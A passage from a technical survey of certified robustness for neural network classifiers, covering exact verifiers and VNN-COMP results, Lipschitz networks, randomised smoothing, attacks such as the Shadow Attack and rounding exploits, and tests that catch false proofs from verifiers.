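Today's best exact verifiers use branch and bound, which starts with a relaxation and splits into cases only where the relaxation fails. Given enough time, it reaches a definite answer for every input. In the one-input example, splitting at x = 0 is enough. If x is negative, both ReLUs are off and the score is 0.6. If x is positive, the first ReLU must be on, so its triangle shrinks to a line and the bound rises to 0.1. Both halves are safe, so the input is certified.

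A yearly competition tests how much verification tools can settle in a reasonable time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against twelve others. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code.

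The progress is clearest on the oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. In the original experiments, verifying one property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Image classifiers are harder to certify. On two CIFAR-100 networks with a few million weights each, α,β-CROWN proved 127 images robust, found adversarial examples for 33, and ran out of time on the other 40. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed this benchmark and left out the images that a simple bound could certify, so the certified share of all images would be higher. The competition also included two small vision transformers, which had two or three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation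 budget of only 1/255.

Ladner and colleagues also report a much larger test on six convolutional networks trained for certification. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image, with 10,000 test images for each network. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Images left unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
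| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In the first two rows, the unsettled images leave the standard network's robust accuracy between 66.04% and 72.62% and the wide network's between 60.28% and 74.61%, so nobody knows which is more robust. At 1,000 seconds each, the 2,994 timeouts in the table took almost 35 days of machine time. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification a major bottleneck for this reason.

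Training a network to be certified at the larger budget, 8/255, also lowers its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 57%, compared with over 99% for ordinary networks.

### Networks whose scores can only change slowly

If a network's scores can move by at most L times the distance that the input moves, the verifier has almost nothing left to do. For the ℓ2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

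radius = margin/(√2 × L),

where the margin is the lead of the top score over the runner-up. The √2 is there because a change in the scores can lower the leader and raise the runner-up at once: a change of length d can close a gap of √2 × d. With L = 1, a budget of 36/255 requires a margin above 0.20. One ordinary run of the network supplies the scores, and a division supplies the certificate.

Any ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, but the easily computed bound on it is usually too large to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues' layer-by-layer bounds give a figure of about 790,000 for AlexNet, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of less than 0.00001. The network has to be built so that L is known and small, usually by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1.

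A large margin does not guarantee robustness without such a constant. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network with L = 1, the formula certified a radius of about 0.24.

Layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 could shrink their inputs, and after thirty such layers the scores would hardly differ between classes. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They also tend to replace the ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero, with functions such as the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1.

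Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training is difficult because an ordinary gradient step makes them non-orthogonal. Adding a penalty to the loss keeps the weights only approximately orthogonal, which is not enough for a strict bound. Another approach is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and use exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for any θ, as the weights. This takes extra computation in every layer at every training step.

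Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead move each matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices. Large networks have to be trained in small steps, so a few matrix multiplications approximate the exact move well, and a correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error. They also prove that a convolution on one channel preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and perhaps flips its sign, so their network replaces convolutions with a shift of some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. These simplifications let them train networks with up to two billion weights, while earlier Lipschitz networks for ImageNet had fewer than 100 million.

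A known L guarantees a certificate for almost every prediction, but the radius may be tiny. Useful radii require a training loss that rewards margins above √2 × L × ε. Training with a larger ε gives larger radii but lowers clean accuracy.

Hu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified robust accuracy is 81.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Much of the gain comes from extra training images made by a diffusion model, which raised the certified accuracy of a network half the size from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255.

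ImageNet is still difficult for certified defences. A network trained for a budget of 36/255 reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy, and a separate network trained for a budget of 1 reached 41.0% and 22.4%. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers reach about 90% clean accuracy. Doubling the network from one to two billion weights raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 21.1% to 22.4%.

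This method mostly does not work on transformers. In a standard attention layer, the weights applied to the input depend partly on the input itself, so there is no limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Votes over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier without analysing its internal structure. It turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often to copies of the image with random Gaussian noise added. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues obtained the first such certificates in 2018 with mathematics from differential privacy, which uses noise to limit how much one person's record can affect a published statistic. A year later, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter found the best possible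 radius for Gaussian noise.

Suppose f gives label A to a noisy copy of x with probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value. An attacker tries to push p below one half by moving the image by δ, which also moves the centre of the noise by δ. How far p drops depends on which inputs f labels A. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all the inputs labelled A on the side that δ points away from.

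That arrangement reduces the problem to one dimension. The boundary lies at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. If the attacker moves the image exactly that far, the centre of the noise sits on the boundary and the vote is tied. After any shorter move, A still has a majority. Since no other arrangement is worse, this holds for every f:

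radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p at least 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 1.28 and the radius is at least 0.64.

Brau and colleagues point out that the randomised smoothing certificate is also a Lipschitz certificate. Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier is, so the noise limits the rate of change, as orthogonal layers do by construction.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network. Instead, the defender runs f on many noisy copies of the input, counts how many receive label A, and calculates a lower bound on p that is correct with, say, 99.9% probability. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies receive label A, the lower bound is about 0.890 and the radius is about 0.61, compared with 0.64 if p were known to be 0.9.

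This is the only source of the failure probability. There is at most a 0.1% chance that the sampled noise makes the estimate too high, in which case the certificate may be false. An attacker can't raise this probability with a cleverer search, because the defender draws fresh noise. Hu and colleagues still consider 0.1% unsuitable for security-critical uses, and object that reducing it takes many more samples. In this example, though, no more samples are needed, because the same 9,000 votes still give a radius of about 0.60 at a failure probability of one in a million.

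The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, one can conclude, at 99.9% confidence, only that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit only to 3.8σ.

Smoothing's bigger drawback is that it is slow. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies took 14 seconds on a single graphics card. The base classifier follows a 2022 design by Nicholas Carlini and others, in which a diffusion model removes the noise and an existing classifier labels the cleaned-up picture. Because this design can use an existing classifier, smoothing is the easiest way to certify a large modern network, including a transformer.

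### Adapting the noise and cutting the cost

Noise with a larger σ allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to classify. The first three rows of the next table use the same classifier with a fixed σ. In the last row, σ depends on the image.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy at radius 0 | At radius 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 1.25 | At 1.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
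| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% |
| chosen per image, after further training | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

One can't simply pick the best σ for each image, because the proof assumes that the noise stays the same when the attacker perturbs the image. If the perturbed image led to a different σ, the certificate would not cover it. Sun and colleagues prove that σ only has to be constant inside the certified ball. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ from a short list, and certify that choice the same way they certify a label. They take the smaller of the two radii as the final radius and add the two failure probabilities.

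Their method beats the previous best scheme with adaptive noise at most radii, for example by 45.27% to 39.15% at radius 0.5. But a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than their method at every radius in the table except the last, needs no further training, and takes about two thirds as long. The adaptive version is useful for getting some certificates at large radii without giving up most of the accuracy at small ones.

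Certification takes less computation if one accepts a weaker guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the thousands of votes with a test on a single noisy copy, such as whether the network's top score exceeds a threshold. The paper sets the threshold using unlabelled images so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though an attacker has changed their label. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs of the network per image. The single-copy test approved 56% with 51 runs, 50 of which were used to choose the label. Sending only the rejected images to full smoothing raised the share to 72% and took 829 runs per image on average.

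The 5% limit is an average over images, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular image. It covers an attacker who perturbs whatever images arrive. An attacker who can also choose the image could search for ones where the test fails, and may find one where it always fails. Ordinary smoothing doesn't have this problem, because its failure probability applies to each image separately.

### Reading the figures side by side

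| Method | What it needs to know | Strength of the certificate | Cost per image | Why a robust image may get no certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact verification | all the weights | certain | seconds to hours | time runs out |
| Relaxation | all the weights | certain | often a few runs of the network | the bound is too loose |
| Lipschitz network | the scores and L | certain | one run | the margin is too small |
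| Randomised smoothing | labels of noisy copies | a small, chosen chance of error | thousands of runs | the vote is too close |

(A smoothing certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may be as fragile as ever.)

Comparing the accuracies takes more care, because the results above for exact verification and relaxation are for ℓ∞, while those for Lipschitz networks and smoothing are for ℓ2.

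| Dataset | Norm and budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | certified training and exact verification (Ladner and colleagues) | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | smoothing with σ = 0.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 74.4% | 52.4% |

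The two ImageNet rows can be compared, and smoothing does much better in both columns. It can use large pretrained classifiers, whereas a Lipschitz network has to be trained from scratch under tight restrictions. But the Lipschitz certificate is certain and takes thousands of times less computation.

The two CIFAR-10 rows are not comparable. An ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 contains an ℓ∞ box of radius only about 0.65/255, so we can infer almost nothing from the 81.7% about robustness to an attacker who may change every value by 8/255. The 81.7% is also not an improvement on the 73.71% that the best network keeps under AutoAttack, because that figure was measured at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

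One can convert certificates between norms, but with some loss of coverage. The corners of the ℓ∞ box of radius 8/255 are at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the image, so a smoothing certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 covers the whole box. Sun and colleagues' adaptive method certifies that radius for 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images, about a quarter of the share certified by training and verifying directly for the box.

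## What a certificate does not guarantee

Certified robust accuracy is measured on images whose correct labels are known, and it counts only those that the classifier labels correctly. Someone who submits a new image gets a label and perhaps a radius, and the radius can be just as large when the label is wrong.

### Stable but wrong

Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong about nearby images. To certify correctness, the system would need the right answer when it is used, and they say no current method comes close to that.

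The small network from earlier shows how an attacker can use this. It answers "yes" when

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.3

is above zero, and at (0.5, 0.5) its robust radius is 0.175. At (1, 0) the score is 1 − 2 − 0.3 = −1.3, so the answer is "no", with a robust radius of 0.325. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" at both points. The second answer is then wrong, yet its radius is nearly twice as large. Both certificates would be true, since the two balls touch only at (0.675, 0.325), where the score is exactly zero.

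Certified balls with different labels cannot overlap. An attacker who wants to turn a correctly classified image with certified radius r into a misclassified one with certified radius r′ must therefore move it by at least r + r′. This exceeds a budget of r, but people may not notice the change, because pixel norms match human perception poorly.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built an attack of this kind, called the Shadow Attack. It has no limit on the norm of the perturbation. For a wrong label t, it tries to

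maximise −loss(x + δ, t) − λ₁C(δ) − λ₂TV(δ) − λ₃D(δ).

C grows when δ shifts the average of a colour channel, TV when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, and D when red, green and blue change by different amounts. The three λs weight these penalties. The result is a smooth change, mostly in brightness, that can be large in norm and still look natural. Against randomised smoothing, the attack averages the loss over 400 noisy copies so that most votes go to the wrong label.

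The table compares the average certified radii of ordinary images with those of the attack images.

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Ordinary images | Shadow Attack images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

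On CIFAR-10, the attack images had the larger radii at every noise level. On ImageNet, their radii were clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels, but the attack tried only ten wrong labels per image there to save computation.

Such a change can be small. If a CIFAR-10 image has both of the average radii at σ = 0.5, the attacker must move it an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that distance changes each value by about 5 out of 255.

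The attack also worked on networks that come with certain rather than probabilistic certificates. For nine small CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an average of 27.9% of ordinary images received the right label and a certificate, while 33.1% of attack images received a wrong label and a certificate. (At 2/255 the paper's text and its table disagree. The text gives about 15% for the attack images and the table implies nearly half.)

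As Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, none of these certificates is false. A certificate for a submitted image x′ means that the classifier gives every image within ε of x′ the same label. If the attacker stayed within the budget, the original is one of those images, so the attack hasn't changed the label. The label is then right if the classifier was right about the original, which the certificate doesn't guarantee. The Shadow Attack changes the label and still obtains a certificate only because it exceeds the budget.

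Certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who knows an image's certified radius needn't search within it, because no adversarial example lies there. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that exploits certificates. It produced norm-minimising adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median perturbation size by more than 10%. Keeping the radii secret doesn't prevent this if the attacker has white-box access, because they can compute the radii themselves.

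### Test images and new inputs

A certified robust accuracy of 35.49% on CIFAR-10 was measured on 10,000 particular test images. It should be accurate to within about one percentage point for new images from the same source, but may be badly off for images from elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained on German traffic signs that labels 96.45% of German test signs correctly, 88.17% of Belgian ones and 81.50% of Chinese ones, counting only kinds of sign that also occur in the German data. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a certified accuracy of, say, 90% on German signs could not hold for the Belgian or Chinese ones.

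Even with the right test set, a user can't tell which group a new image belongs to without certifying it, and some methods are too slow to certify every input. Brau and colleagues rule out exact verification for real-time systems, at least for networks of interesting size, and consider even the faster relaxations too slow.

When certification fails, the system can return the label without a guarantee, give no answer (abstain), or pass the input to a person or a slower method.

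Refusing to answer without a certificate discards correct answers. The CIFAR-10 network with 35.49% certified accuracy at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.19%, so this policy would reject 38% of its correct answers. For the Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues, with 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, the loss is about 12%. If a person checked the rejected images instead, more than a fifth of all the first network's images would go to review even though their labels were already right.

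An attacker can also cause refusals without changing any label. Suppose the small network's owner accepts an answer only if its radius is at least 0.1. The input (0.5, 0.5) passes. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 moves it to (0.6, 0.4), where the score is 0.3 and the answer is still "yes". The radius there is only 0.3/4 = 0.075, so the system refuses.

In general, moving an input by d can reduce its robust radius by as much as d, so an image needs an initial radius of 2ε to be sure of passing the check after an attack of size ε. If a system refuses uncertified inputs but has to keep answering under attack, the relevant figure is therefore its certified accuracy at twice the budget. For Hu and colleagues' network and a budget of 36/255, that figure is between 55.8% and 81.7%. Refusals may be enough for an attacker who only wants to overload the human reviewers or make a machine stop.

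Refusing doesn't stop the Shadow Attack, either, because its images arrive with certificates.

### Certificates for rotations, patches and other changes

A slightly rotated photograph usually lies far outside the norm ball around the original, so an ordinary certificate doesn't cover it. But a proof can cover any precisely described set of permitted inputs, not just a ball.

A change in brightness adds the same amount b to every value. For the small network at (0.5, 0.5), this keeps x₁ − x₂ at zero and makes the score 0.7 + 2b. The answer is "yes" for every b above −0.35, so the network tolerates twice as much darkening as it does arbitrary changes.

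In 2021, Linyi Li and colleagues extended randomised smoothing to such changes with a framework called TSS (transformation-specific smoothing). For brightness, it adds the same random amount to every pixel value instead of separate noise to each. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, brightening by b and then by b′ is the same as brightening once by b + b′. The voting argument therefore works as before, with b in place of δ, and gives a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) in units of brightness. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.26. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change that large has an ℓ2 length of about 14, far beyond the radii in the table above.

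Rotation and scaling are harder because the software has to fit the changed image back onto the pixel grid. Rotating by 10° twice doesn't give quite the same pixels as rotating by 20°. TSS therefore checks closely spaced angles and bounds how much the pixels can change between neighbouring ones. An ordinary ℓ2 certificate at each angle then covers the angles in between. On ImageNet, TSS reached a certified accuracy of 30.4% for all rotations of up to 30° in either direction.

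*PatchCleanser*, the patch defence mentioned earlier, makes copies of the picture and masks a different part of each. The masks are large enough, and close enough together, that at least one hides the attacker's patch completely, wherever it is. If all the masked copies get the same label, the defence returns it. If the labels differ, the defence takes each copy with a minority label and adds a second mask, trying each position in turn. It accepts the minority label only if the second mask never changes it.

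The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If it does and an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that hides the patch leaves an image that gets the right label under every second mask. A wrong minority label always fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. For a square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, *PatchCleanser* had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. However, the defender must assume a maximum patch size.

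The verification competition includes other kinds of change as well.

| Change | How the benchmark describes the permitted inputs | Results of the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025° | the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement | 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 100 problems |
| Digit leans to one side (shear) | images that a second network generates from a small range of settings | 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples in 72 problems |
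| Sentence reworded without changing its meaning | the smallest box around the numerical codes of known rewordings | 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples in 1,080 problems |

How useful a proof is depends on how well the set it covers matches real inputs. The box for the camera contains many pictures that no camera position would produce. These extra pictures can make a proof fail, but they can't make a successful proof wrong. With shear, the proof covers the digits that the second network generates, and real slanted handwriting may look different. A new rewording of a sentence may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

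Separate certificates also don't cover combinations of changes. The small network tolerates darkening by up to 0.35 and arbitrary changes of less than 0.175. But an attacker who darkens the input by 0.2 and then changes each value by 0.1 can reach (0.4, 0.2), where the score is −0.1 and the answer is wrong, even though each change is within its own limit. To cover the combination, someone has to define the combined changes as one set and prove the claim for that set. No such set includes everything that Gilmer and colleagues' realistic attackers might submit.

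### When the program rounds

Proofs usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers. The program that runs it typically stores about seven significant digits of each number and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different chips add long sums in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on two machines.

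In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit this. They adjusted test images until an exact verifier could only just certify them, then searched for nearby inputs on which rounding changed the program's label. They found adversarial examples inside balls that the verifier had certified as free of them. They also constructed a network for which a verifier based on relaxations gave wrong results.

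Rounding errors are tiny, so an image whose label has a comfortable lead is in little danger. A defender who knows how large the errors can be can also allow for them. Suppose each score that a Lipschitz network computes is within e of its exact value. The computed lead may be off by 2e at the original image and by another 2e at the attacker's image, so the safe radius is

(margin − 4e)/(√2 × L).

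With a margin of 0.2, L = 1 and e = 0.00001, the radius shrinks from 0.14142 to 0.14139.

The hard part is finding a value of e that is valid for a deep network on the machine that will run it. In 2025, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity proved that even verifiers that account for their own rounding may bound only the exact score, not the score the deployed program computes. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in use than under verification. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but a dishonest outside supplier could build one, like the company in Goldwasser and colleagues' bank example.

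Rounding has affected results in the verification competition. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and not on another. They scored the tools twice, first counting only counterexamples that violated the property exactly and then allowing a tolerance of 0.000001. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the tool NNV claimed proofs for 190 of 200 problems and came first of five under exact scoring. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as false and NNV came last.

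Ladner and colleagues explain in their 2026 report that allowing a tolerance relaxes a condition and so changes the problem. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one. In 2026, the organisers therefore required counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly. If a counterexample's output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it still got its points, but the organisers didn't use that counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

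### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and can contain ordinary bugs. These are hard to notice, because when a tool reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, the proof may be correct or the counterexample may not have been found yet. On the transformer benchmark in 2026, for example, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 images, while the overall winner managed 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved 35 and the winner 127. The organisers gave ACT full marks on the transformer benchmark because no tool had found a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal false proofs.

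The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to catch false proofs. Its networks contain planted counterexamples that PGD and similar attacks have trouble finding. All 50 problems in the 2025 version had one, so any proof reported for them had to be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second overall in that year's competition, reported proofs for 12 of them, and CORA for 18. Exact scoring counted these 30 answers as correct, and only scoring with a tolerance marked them as false.

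The 2026 version mixed problems with and without planted counterexamples. The next table also gives each tool's 2026 totals for all the regular benchmarks. The penalties cover false proofs as well as counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check, so the 2026 columns overstate the number of false certificates.

| Tool | False proofs in SoundnessBench 2025 (50 problems) | Penalties in SoundnessBench 2026 (60 problems) | All penalties, 2026 | All correct answers, 2026 |
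| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3,164 |
| vibecheck | did not compete | 0 | 0 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | no answers | 0 | 0 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 12 | 8 | 94 | 2,637 |
| CORA | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1,776 |
| nnenum | no answers | no answers | 58 | 1,378 |
| Agate | did not compete | no answers | 955 | 254 |

A last-minute bug that corrupted Agate's counterexamples caused much of its penalty total. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties, and nnenum 54 of its 58, on the benchmark of reworded sentences.

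The best tools are now very reliable by this measure. α,β-CROWN, for example, gave more than three thousand correct answers and received one penalty. It still matters which program produced a certificate, since about 3% of NeuralSAT's scored answers were wrong or unsupported.

### Rounding-aware bounds and checkable proofs

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The bounds get slightly looser but stay valid for the exact function. PyRAT's developers say its bounds account for rounding on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics cards. PyRAT had no penalties in 2026 and two in 2025 under the tolerant scoring.

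Developers can also test the bounds a verifier computes. ACT, for example, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results fall within these bounds. A result outside them reveals a bug, but a clean run, like a failed attack, doesn't show that the verifier is free of bugs.

Checkable proofs give stronger protection against bugs in the verifier. The verifier outputs each step of its argument, and a much simpler program checks them. For the one-input network that branch and bound certified by splitting at x = 0, the proof would list the two cases, with a lower bound of 0.6 in one and 0.1 in the other. The checker would only have to confirm that the cases cover the whole range and that both bounds follow from the weights, without working out where to split. A correct checker will reject a false claim even if a bug in the search produced it. Several groups have published methods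 for producing such proofs, and the competition's organisers hope to require them eventually.

A checker that uses exact fractions removes rounding from the proof, but the program that later runs the network may still round. That program needs its own error bound, or arithmetic that doesn't round, as in networks that compute only with whole numbers.
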